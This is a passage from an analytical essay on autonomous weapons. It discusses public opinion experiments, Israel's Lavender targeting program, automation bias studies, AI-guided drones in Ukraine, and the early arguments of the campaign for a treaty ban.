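In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had loaded the question by describing the weapons' advantages as facts and never mentioning robots that malfunctioned or killed civilians. She compared this to asking people about torture after telling them to assume that it works. Some will be swayed, but in her view conscience is what holds people back from doing what seems useful. She added that about half of Horowitz's respondents still opposed the weapons after he told them to assume that they were necessary and effective. That figure is hard to interpret, since it is no lower than the 48 per cent who were opposed before hearing about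 any advantages.

Carpenter and Horowitz were partly answering different questions. Carpenter's neutral wording is better for learning what people think now, while Horowitz's method is better for learning what they would think if the weapons performed well, even though his treatments tested only advantages. The choice of advantage also matters, because someone who changes their mind to protect their own country's troops may be setting conscience aside, as Carpenter says, but someone who does so to spare foreign civilians may be following it. Carpenter counted the protection of civilians as a moral reason, although few of the supporters in her survey gave it.

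### Telling people that the machine is more accurate

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested this reason directly in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. In June 2022 they gave 999 American adults a story about a UN-mandated force fighting the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander wants to attack a suspected training camp in a village and can use either a drone whose remote pilot picks the target or one that picks the target itself. All respondents read that the strike might hit civilians by mistake. The researchers then divided them at random into five groups, gave four groups further information, and asked everyone which drone the commander should use. Anyone who answered "neither" then had to choose one.

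| Further information | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Both drones are equally likely to misidentify civilians | about 13% |
| Equally likely, and officers will answer for unlawful deaths | about 16% |
| The piloted drone is somewhat more likely to misidentify civilians | about 61% |
| The piloted drone is much more likely to misidentify civilians | about 66% |

The shares after the first are calculated from the odds ratios that the researchers reported. An odds ratio compares two groups' odds of choosing something, where the odds are the number of people who choose it divided by the number who don't. A modest advantage in accuracy multiplied the odds of choosing the autonomous drone by 10.2, compared with equal risk. A larger advantage multiplied them by only a further 1.2, and that difference could be due to chance. Telling people that the risks were equal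 doubled the odds compared with telling them nothing, but this result did not hold up when the researchers excluded respondents who had misremembered the risk.

People who hear nothing about accuracy tend to assume that the machine is worse. Another 300 Americans, asked to guess, put the risk of misidentifying a target at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. For each percentage point that a person's guess was more favourable to the autonomous drone, the odds of choosing it were 3.6 per cent higher. At that rate, closing the average 18-point gap would multiply the odds by about 1.9, close to the doubling in the group that read that the risks were equal. Mistaken beliefs about accuracy could therefore explain some of the initial aversion, but far from all of it, since about 87 per cent of that group still chose the piloted drone.

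### How much aversion remains

When the risk is equal, choosing a pilot leads to no extra civilian deaths. In the groups where a pilot would put more civilians in danger, 39 and 34 per cent still chose the pilot. Comparing the groups suggests that about half of the respondents wanted a human to decide only if this caused no extra civilian deaths, and that roughly a third wanted a human even if it did.

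The larger advantage in accuracy persuaded few of that last third, as one would expect if they objected on principle. But some of them may not have believed the numbers, and others may have wanted no strike at all and chosen the pilot only because they had to choose. The scenario also left some risk to civilians, so no participant faced the perfect-machine question.

The respondents' other answers give little support to the idea that accountability or dignity drove their choices. Promising that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference to which drone they chose. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely to choose one. A month after the main experiment, the researchers questioned 836 of the original respondents about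 human dignity. Those more concerned about it had been less likely on average to choose the autonomous drone, but the link was not significant in the groups that had read that this drone was more accurate. In the survey of 1,037, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by one type of drone and being killed by the other, although 41 per cent thought killing by a computer program was less ethical.

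Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite a 2020 Ipsos poll in which 66 per cent of those who opposed autonomous weapons agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line", while 42 per cent worried about malfunctions. In the experiment, however, it was information about errors that changed people's choices.

In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded to information about risk in similar ways, though support was higher in China than elsewhere. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which answers a worry that the terrorist scenarios in earlier studies had made the weapons look more acceptable.

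### Nine countries in 2026

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an early 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Finland, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite pictures to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system received the lowest average rating in every country, but that average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain (3.89).

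The same people strongly agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control, a principle that an autonomous defence system violates. In Germany, the principle scored 6.17 out of 7 and the system scored 4.15. In France, the scores were 6.12 and 4.42. People may have seen a defensive system as an exception, or agreed with the principle without applying it to the example.

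Jungherr and colleagues also found that principled opposition to machines that kill by themselves had almost no association with support for the six uses taken together. As one would expect, it was more closely associated with support for the autonomous defence system alone, but the standardised association was only −0.17, compared with 0.74 for the belief that AI benefits society. Because this was a survey and not an experiment, it can't show that this belief caused the support. The researchers also did not vary the system's accuracy, so their results do not show how many people would still object to an accurate one.

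### Why a poll is not consent

Even if two-thirds of survey respondents prefer the more accurate machine, their answers do not amount to public consent, because holding an opinion is different from giving permission. A woman who tells a pollster that the police should search more homes has not given them permission to search her own. To consent, she would have to know that her answer would give someone power over her, and usually she would also have to be able to withdraw her consent.

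Two-thirds of respondents cannot consent for the remaining third. A vote can bind a minority because everyone knows beforehand that it will, and because the minority can argue its case and try again later, but a survey has no such rules. On a procedural account of authority, even unanimous survey answers would not authorise a weapon, though they might persuade a parliament to do so. On Raz's account, the answers matter even less, because authority depends on whether the machine actually does better, not on whether people think it does.

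Polls are more relevant to the Martens clause, which refers to the public's conscience rather than its permission. They can be evidence of what people find abhorrent, especially if researchers ask for reasons, as Carpenter did. But the experiments suggest that people's answers may change as the technology does. A lawyer who cites today's 61 per cent would have to accept a later poll with the opposite result, or explain why only objections that people would keep even if the weapons were accurate count as conscience.

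The surveys also questioned the wrong people for some purposes. Americans chose which drone should attack a village in Nigeria, but no Nigerians were surveyed. The Americans' answers may help show what they would let their own government do, but they cannot show that the villagers or the fighters in the camp had accepted either drone. Jungherr and colleagues did not survey Ukraine or any other country with a war on its own territory.

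## The Lavender system in Gaza and the human who only approves

Rosendorf and colleagues' experiment left out a third arrangement, in which a machine picks the target and a human approves it. Israeli intelligence officers have said they worked this way in Gaza in late 2023, and one said he spent about twenty seconds on each approval.

In April 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces. In it, six officers who had served in the war described a program called Lavender, which marked people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender did not launch weapons itself, so it was a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, and formally there was always a human in the loop.

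### How Lavender scored people

By the officers' account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and then searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of what could raise a person's score in a program like this, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak the program marked about 37,000 people, most of them junior.

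The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and only after an officer had cross-checked the evidence against each one. After Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing this way, which made the old procedure too slow. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found 90 per cent of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the program's lists without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why it had marked someone.

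For junior militants, the only remaining identity check was an officer confirming that the target was a man, for instance by listening to his voice. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. One officer, called B. in the article, said that he did this dozens of times a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The army also limited how many civilians a strike could kill. The officers said that in the first weeks the limit was 15 or 20 for each junior militant.

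The voice check could catch few of Lavender's mistakes. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name. B. said most of its mistakes came from militants who had given their phones to a son, an older brother or some other man. Suppose a list of 1,000 people includes 100 marked by mistake, 20 of them women. The check removes the 20 women and leaves 80 wrongly marked men among the remaining 980 people, so the error rate falls only from 10 to about 8 per cent.

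The true error rate may also have been higher than 10 per cent. The check measured whether people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, a vaguer criterion than whether the army could lawfully attack them. It also measured the program's accuracy at a particular time, whereas B. said that officers attacked people with lower scores on days when targets ran out.

### What the army says, and what others have found

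The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), which the army updated in October 2026, describes the steps before a strike. An analyst must examine the intelligence independently, and being in the database is never enough to make someone a target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the expected civilian harm from that attack.

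Much of this describes the rules, while the officers described what people did, so both accounts could be partly true. An army can require an independent examination but accept a voice check as one when it is in a hurry. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The two sides contradict each other on whether any program predicts who is a militant. The army's denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's artificial intelligence centre. In footage that +972 obtained, he described a program that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, though he stressed that people make the decisions.

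Later reporting supports parts of the officers' story. Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'*, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that for years analysts had needed at least two independent sources for each target, which a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate. A former senior official told the Post that intelligence reports often did not show commanders whether a finding came from a person or a program. The IDF replied that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. The New York Times, in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), found that Israel had severely weakened its safeguards for civilians and adopted flawed methods of finding targets. Country News reports that the Times interviewed more than 25 people who had helped to select or vet targets, and that the military acknowledged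 changing its rules of engagement after 7 October but said it had kept to the law.

The twenty-second figure is less certain. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the Post's reporting and call the early claim that approvers had only seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target Israeli commanders required. The officers' accounts are also not fully consistent. The army reportedly approved the lists about two weeks into the war, yet one officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection.

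### When an approval is a decision

If B. described his work correctly, a human approved each of those targets. Whether that approval is enough depends on why someone wants a human to decide.

If a human approver is there to prevent errors, they must be able to find the machine's mistakes. That takes evidence the machine did not supply, the skill to interpret it and enough time. Without that evidence, even a careful approver is no help. In February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children, although somebody had known that the target was a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found two central failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not exchange information.

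Accountability requires an approver who knows the grounds for the strike, has time to think about them and can refuse. The Israeli officers said they were expected to treat Lavender's output much like an order and did not have to know the reasons for it. It would be unfair to make B. answer alone for a strike on those terms. Other people had more knowledge and more power, including whoever set the threshold and whoever judged that one mistake in ten was acceptable. Another officer, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to a program that tracked when targets came home, because the number of attacks had fallen. He told +972 that in retrospect "it seems like a serious decision I made". Such people can be held liable under the rules on commanders and accomplices, but a human approval at the end of the process may draw attention away from them.

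Under the objection from dignity, having a responsible officer is not enough. Someone has to consider whether this man needs to die, and a person who is only listening for a male voice doesn't do that. Wood and Rebera mention "naked soldier" cases, in which a soldier is a lawful target but is bathing or enjoying the sunshine, and the person aiming at him hesitates. An attacker might also hesitate to kill a man at home with his children at night. According to the officers, the army preferred to strike people at home because they were easier to find there. A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilians would also settle the most important question before anyone knew who was in the house, as the German airliner law did. The IDF says it makes no such assessments by category.

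An approver who followed the army's written procedure could meet all these demands, but a process can also meet one and fail another. The hand-checked sample was a safety measure, and the army may have learned more about Lavender's errors from it than from thousands of voice checks, but a person who inspects a sample has not considered the people outside it. An officer who spent an hour on every file and always agreed with the machine would not improve accuracy, but might satisfy Heyns. If Lavender had made no mistakes, the safety argument would have given no reason to keep B. in the process, though the other two arguments would still have required someone to do a different job from his.

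### Experiments on people who check machine advice

Even an approver with time and evidence may show automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is algorithm aversion. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes had correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it.

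Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both errors in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some of the aircraft's features were hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

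People with the least background in artificial intelligence had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after receiving the algorithm's advice. The estimate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these numbers are better evidence of who defers to a machine than of who is misled by one.

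Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring mistakes. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the algorithm was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers' adjusted estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

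The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it was not (4.6 per cent), and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with artificial intelligence may explain the cadets' better results. This is possible, but the cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the civilians, and were already better at recognising the aircraft, with 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. The researchers adjusted for practice scores but could not rule out the effects of every other difference.

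They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The totals are about as large as the number of all easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, so the figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. It therefore probably overstates how much people distrusted the advice.

Participants in the experiment could use their own judgement more easily than B. could under the conditions he described. They gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, and the evidence was on the screen. B. started from the machine's answer, did not have to look at the evidence, and worked for superiors who, he said, shouted for more targets. If cadets in the experiment followed a wrong algorithm about one time in twelve, officers in B.'s position would probably follow one far more often.

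Accuracy can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. The same thing seems to have happened with Lavender. B. said officers checked for mistakes at first but stopped once they saw that the program was usually right.

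### Better review, or none

One response is to make the human review more than a formality. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures. An army could require approvers to record their own view before they see the machine's, as the participants in the experiments did, and could add known mistakes to the list to test which approvers catch them. Israel's earlier rule required two independent sources as well as a senior officer and a lawyer, which shows that an army can run a much more demanding review than a voice check.

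Reviewing each target properly would take much more time. At twenty seconds each, 100 analysts could approve 37,000 people as targets in about two hours. If a proper review took an hour, which is a guess and may be too low, the same analysts would need 37 ten-hour days. Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited resource that runs down when people are tired or overloaded and recovers with rest and experience. On their view, an army cannot get more of it simply by ordering people to approve more targets.

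Some of the officers defended the lack of checks. One told +972 that in war there is no time to examine the evidence against every junior militant, so an army has to accept the machine's margin of error. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly". They did not propose removing the human altogether, but their reasoning leads there. If the approver adds nothing, the army could drop the pretence of human review, treat the machine's output as the decision, and name the commander who set the threshold as the person responsible.

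For someone who cares only about errors, this is a serious proposal, and its merit depends on how many mistakes a real reviewer would catch. B.'s point about coldness, which is also Arkin's argument that machines kill without anger, is weaker than it looks because people chose Lavender's threshold and the number of civilians who could die with each target. Another officer, D., thought that the policy on civilian deaths "had an element of revenge". Even if the program was cold, angry people could still decide how many names it produced and what happened to the people named.

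Those who object on grounds of accountability or dignity can agree that the human approval is a pretence and draw the opposite conclusion, that the army must not strike anyone whose case a human has not properly considered. The number of strikes would then depend on how many cases people could consider, not on how many names a program could produce. But one of the officers said that the army stopped bombing junior militants in their homes in Gaza mainly to avoid wasting bombs.

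## Drones in Ukraine that choose their own targets

The officers who used Lavender could have refused to approve a name. According to press reports, nobody had that chance in two attacks in Ukraine, because no human saw the target before the weapon chose it. Ukraine reportedly carried out the first, a test near Bakhmut in 2024 that killed Russian soldiers. The second was a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 that killed three civilians.

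### A test that nobody watched

The Bakhmut test became public in June 2026, when the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described it to New Scientist at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) repeats his account. Ten small drones flew to the front in "Terminator Mode", searched for targets and attacked them. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

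Even on this account, nobody saw the soldiers die. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that such killings have happened. The government has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites a report that no weapon able to find and pursue several kinds of target without human action had appeared by the end of 2025, more than a year after the supposed test.

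Kokhanovskyy supplies this technology and gains if people believe it works, but his story also embarrasses his own government, whose rules require a human to verify targets in the final stage of an attack. His account is plausible, but it rests on his word alone, so *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) goes too far in stating as fact that the drones killed at least two combatants. These would not have been the first deaths from an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, which includes landmines.

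### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for the second event is much better. In the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) describes how a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station on 6 July, crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told the newspaper that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station, where its software would choose the exact target, most likely a propane tank.

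Nobody disputes the deaths. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones of this kind, and the manufacturer Nvidia confirmed from photographs that each contained one of its Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. The other details come from Ukrainian investigators, who said that the drones had cameras but no antennas, that about six flew together without transmitting radio signals, and that the unencrypted computer held pictures of the terrain and code for recognising certain targets.

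The computer alone is weak evidence that the software chose the target, because drones that follow a human's choice can carry one too. The missing antenna suggests that no pilot steered the drone by radio, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either. The code is therefore the most important evidence, and only the Ukrainian investigators have described it.

If they are right, the software was aiming at an object and failed to get past a building, rather than mistaking three civilians for soldiers. A drone that steered better would have spared these three people but might have blown up a propane tank, with worse results. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that weapons designed only to attack objects are less fraught than those designed to attack people, especially if the objects have nobody in them, such as incoming missiles. That is reasonable for missiles,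 but an attack on a petrol pump can kill people standing next to it.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But the operators also selected the petrol station. If it had no military use, attacking it was unlawful whichever fuel tank the software picked, and on Heller's reading of the law a court could convict the people who knowingly ordered the attack. It would be harder to hold anyone responsible if the operators had sent the drone to look for military trucks and it had hit a delivery van instead.

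### What jamming does to a piloted drone

Most drones in this war have a remote pilot, who watches through the drone's camera and steers by radio. Both armies jam the radio signals. *The Tragedy of Productivity* cites an estimate that about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because of jamming or because the target is out of radio range. An army therefore often has to choose between a drone that can finish the attack alone and one that will probably fail.

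The usual solution to jamming is "last-mile targeting". According to The Kyiv Independent, the pilot selects an object on the screen while the video still works, and the drone keeps heading for it after the link fails. A human picks the target, so these drones are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here, but the human cannot reconsider once the link fails. In a test near Kyiv that WhoWhatWhy watched, a drone locked on to an old Lada and dived at it, and the operator called off the attack just before impact. If the link had been jammed, the operator could not have done so, even if civilians had just got into the car.

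*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the Washington research institute CSIS based on dozens of interviews, found that autonomous navigation, including guidance over the last stretch of flight, raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. An army could therefore send one or two drones at each target instead of eight or nine. Kirichenko (2025) gives a smaller improvement, from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. CSIS adds that the drones are not very precise, and that Ukrainian forces expect them to strike within a "reasonable radius", not on a specific point.

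Last-mile targeting cannot help if the link fails before the pilot finds a target. Suppose that of 100 drones, 20 keep their link throughout, 30 lose it after the pilot has chosen a target, and 50 lose it before. Ordinary drones could complete at most 20 attacks, drones with last-mile targeting 50, and drones that find their own targets all 100. The incentive to remove the human is therefore strongest when no human can see what the drone is about to hit. Some Ukrainian drones may already be able to work this way. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an interview with a Ukrainian drone technology company, soldiers of the Khartiia brigade said in March that their Bumblebee drones could operate with or without a pilot, even under jamming.

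The army also wants to protect its pilots. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that one Ukrainian brigade said it lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, and that front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have. The danger to pilots is a reason to move them away from the front, but not to stop them from choosing targets. Ukraine's near-term goal is to let pilots fly drones from anywhere in the country.

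Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Russia attached fibre-optic cables to its drones to carry the pilot's signals without radio. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that this had worked far better than the AI approach. A cable limits where a drone can fly, but it lets a human control the attack to the end.

### Hitting a target and recognising one

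A hit rate measures how often drones reach what they are aimed at. A strike on a truck counts as a hit whether the driver is a soldier or a farmer, so a rise in the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent is not evidence that a drone can safely choose its own targets.

Most available figures on recognition concern vehicles and other equipment. In *Smart weapons*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports that its Avengers software detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment visible in video streams, taking 2.2 seconds per item. The ministry does not report how often the software marks a civilian vehicle as a military one, and nobody can calculate the danger to civilians without that number.

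*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available recognition programs on new military images. Larger programs did better than smaller ones, and extra training on aerial pictures helped, but all struggled with small objects seen from the air. Armies that train programs on their own battlefield footage should get better results. The finding still matters for cheap drones because CSIS found that Ukrainian companies often build on open-source programs and prefer small ones that run on inexpensive chips.

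Telling soldiers from civilians is harder than finding a tank. In UNITED24 Media's *No Hiding for Russian Troops as Ukrainian Ground Drones Gain AI Vision*, the maker of one Ukrainian ground robot says the robot has a mode that "specifically detects people", which is not the same as detecting soldiers. A separate mode alerts the operator to any movement in the picture. Forces News' *Ukraine trains army of robot drones to identify Russian troops* describes efforts to teach drones to recognise Russian soldiers by their uniforms and the way they move.

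Russian soldiers know that drones are looking for them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025) reports that some have worn civilian clothes or Ukrainian uniforms and driven civilian vehicles, and that Russia has sent wounded men back into combat on crutches. Software that looked for Russian uniforms would miss the disguised soldiers. Less strict software would catch more of them, but also more civilians. A Ukrainian soldier named Illia, who liked the technology, told AI Frontiers that AI guidance "locks onto a target regardless of whether it's a civilian vehicle or not". This is one soldier's observation, but it is what one would expect of software built to follow an object, and it matters little as long as a pilot has chosen the object.

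The Bakhmut drones may not have distinguished between people at all. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. If he meant this literally, the safety of civilians depended entirely on whoever chose where and when to use the drones. Choosing a stretch of front that civilians had left might protect them well enough, but it would not protect a soldier who wanted to surrender, because no operator can see him through a drone without a video link.

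### How armies got around the question of accuracy

Arkin and his critics disagreed about whether machines could ever tell combatants from civilians well enough, but agreed that the answer mattered. In both of these attacks, as reported, someone removed the human from the decision before anybody had publicly shown that the machine could make this distinction well. The machine was attractive because it could attack without a radio link. The people who launched the drones bypassed a rule that machines must not choose targets until they are accurate enough.

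So far, this is known to have happened only in tests. Ukraine has also tested drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, but no deaths there are known. The defence ministry still says that a human makes the final decision. Yet officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with manufacturers. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), Amy McAuliffe writes that she fears such incentives will completely displace human targeting.

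A supporter of the drones could reply that they should be compared with artillery rather than with a careful pilot whose signal the enemy has jammed. Kramer mentions experts who think armies should one day be required to put AI in their weapons, because an ordinary shell cannot check what it is about to hit. If an army facing jamming would otherwise shell a village, even mediocre target recognition might save lives there. This is Arkin's argument with an easier standard to meet, but it still requires knowing the drones' error rate, and it assumes that the drones would replace the shelling rather than add to it.

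Drones that choose their own targets also make accountability difficult. An officer who accepts responsibility in advance has to know what the weapon will attack, and an investigator has to be able to find out what it did attack. Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the drone's list of targets only because the Russians had not encrypted it. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to stop the enemy from copying it. Encryption would also keep outside investigators from reading the software after a bad strike. An army could keep a copy of the software and orders for every launch, which would show what people had told the drone to attack but not what its camera picked up.

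Some soldiers who would fight beside these weapons have asked for limits. Vasyl, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, told AI Frontiers that AI should only guide munitions to coordinates that people set beforehand. Another soldier, Danilo, wanted a human involved in every process. Neither man speaks for the army, but both have more reason than most to want drones that reach their targets.

### May an invaded country use a worse machine?

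Unlike Arkin's argument, the argument from military necessity supports robots even if they kill more civilians than human soldiers would. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", and that international law will always clash with this to some extent. His prediction is probably correct, but it doesn't settle whether such a country is entitled to use any means possible.

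The case for allowing these drones starts from the harm that follows when attacks fail. If Ukraine's drones do not stop an assault, Ukrainian soldiers die, and the people in the next town may come under occupation. Failed attacks also mean more launches. Suppose an army has to destroy 75 vehicles. It needs 500 launches if its drones succeed 15 per cent of the time, but only 100 if they succeed 75 per cent of the time. The more reliable drones could be five times as likely to kill a civilian on each launch and still kill no more civilians in total. An army that insisted on the more discriminating drones might therefore lose the town without reducing civilian deaths.

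But the laws of war do not let an army aim at civilians, or skip feasible checks, because it is losing. Those who wrote the rules already allowed for military necessity, in rules such as proportionality. The rules also bind both sides. Only Ukraine is defending itself, which matters a great deal to the justice of the war, but Russian commanders can claim necessity too. No court could settle the dispute in time to help the people near the target.

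Those people can reply that a soldier may choose to risk his own life on an unreliable weapon, but he cannot make that choice for a family living beside the road. Residents of a Ukrainian town under attack might reasonably prefer a flawed defence to none, and they can complain to the government that provides it. People in Crimea have no such influence over Ukraine's tests, and the people at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia gained nothing from Russia's. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an ICRC blog post shaped by work in the Global South, predicts that the people who suffer most from automated force will be those with the least means to make such weapons or defend themselves against them.

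Civilians can demand that someone estimate the risk to them before imposing it, but they cannot demand to face no risk at all, because that would rule out most artillery too. A commander cannot judge proportionality without some idea of how often the drone mistakes a family car for an army vehicle. An emergency might therefore justify using a drone that is known to be somewhat worse than a pilot, as long as the expected harm stays proportionate, but it does not justify using one whose errors nobody has measured.

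The argument from necessity supports autonomy only where human control is impractical. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming drones without a human approving each shot, and The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths, including civilian ones. The incoming drones have nobody aboard, and a human may be too slow to stop them. The argument is much weaker for drones that hunt people across an area, especially where a pilot could have made the same attack with a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

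## The campaign and the UN talks on a treaty, 2013 to 2026

An interceptor that destroys incoming drones and a drone that hunts soldiers are both autonomous weapons, but few people want a treaty to treat them alike. What a treaty should forbid depends on what is wrong with the weapons, and campaigners have not always objected to them for the same reason since 2013.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, formed in autumn 2012 with Human Rights Watch as its coordinator. Its early case was mostly about civilians, which made good tactical sense.

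### An argument that had worked twice

In the 1990s, campaigners against landmines said that mines "cannot distinguish between a soldier and an innocent civilian", and in 1997 governments agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. Campaigners then turned to cluster munitions, because unexploded bomblets, like mines, kill civilians long after a war ends. A 2008 treaty banned them. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, a 2019 paper by Rosert and Sauer, two political scientists at German universities, showed how closely the case against autonomous weapons followed these campaigns.

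The argument that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate is convenient because it needs no new principle. The laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, or whose effects cannot be confined to one, so campaigners only have to show that a new weapon is one of them. When Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons in 2011, it mainly asked whether they were "inherently indiscriminate". In 2019 the campaign was still warning that machines lacked the judgement to "distinguish civilian from combatant" and would make "tragic mistakes".

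A pressure plate, however, will never learn to tell a farmer from a soldier, and software might.

### Rosert and Sauer's warning

Rosert and Sauer wanted a ban, and they agreed with the campaigners that neither existing nor foreseeable software could reliably recognise a civilian. But they thought the campaign relied too heavily on this argument. They considered it unlikely but possible that machines would one day acquire something equivalent to a commander's common sense, so the argument had a "possible expiration date". Opponents of a ban were already exploiting this possibility, and campaigners were caught up in what Rosert and Sauer considered rather pointless debates about hypothetical machines.

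Rosert and Sauer also disliked what the argument implied about soldiers. If autonomous weapons are wrong only because they hit civilians, sending one to kill soldiers is acceptable as long as no civilian gets hurt. They noticed that even writers who appealed to dignity often had in mind civilians, or soldiers who were surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Rosert and Sauer held that a machine's decision to kill also wrongs a soldier who is fit and fighting.

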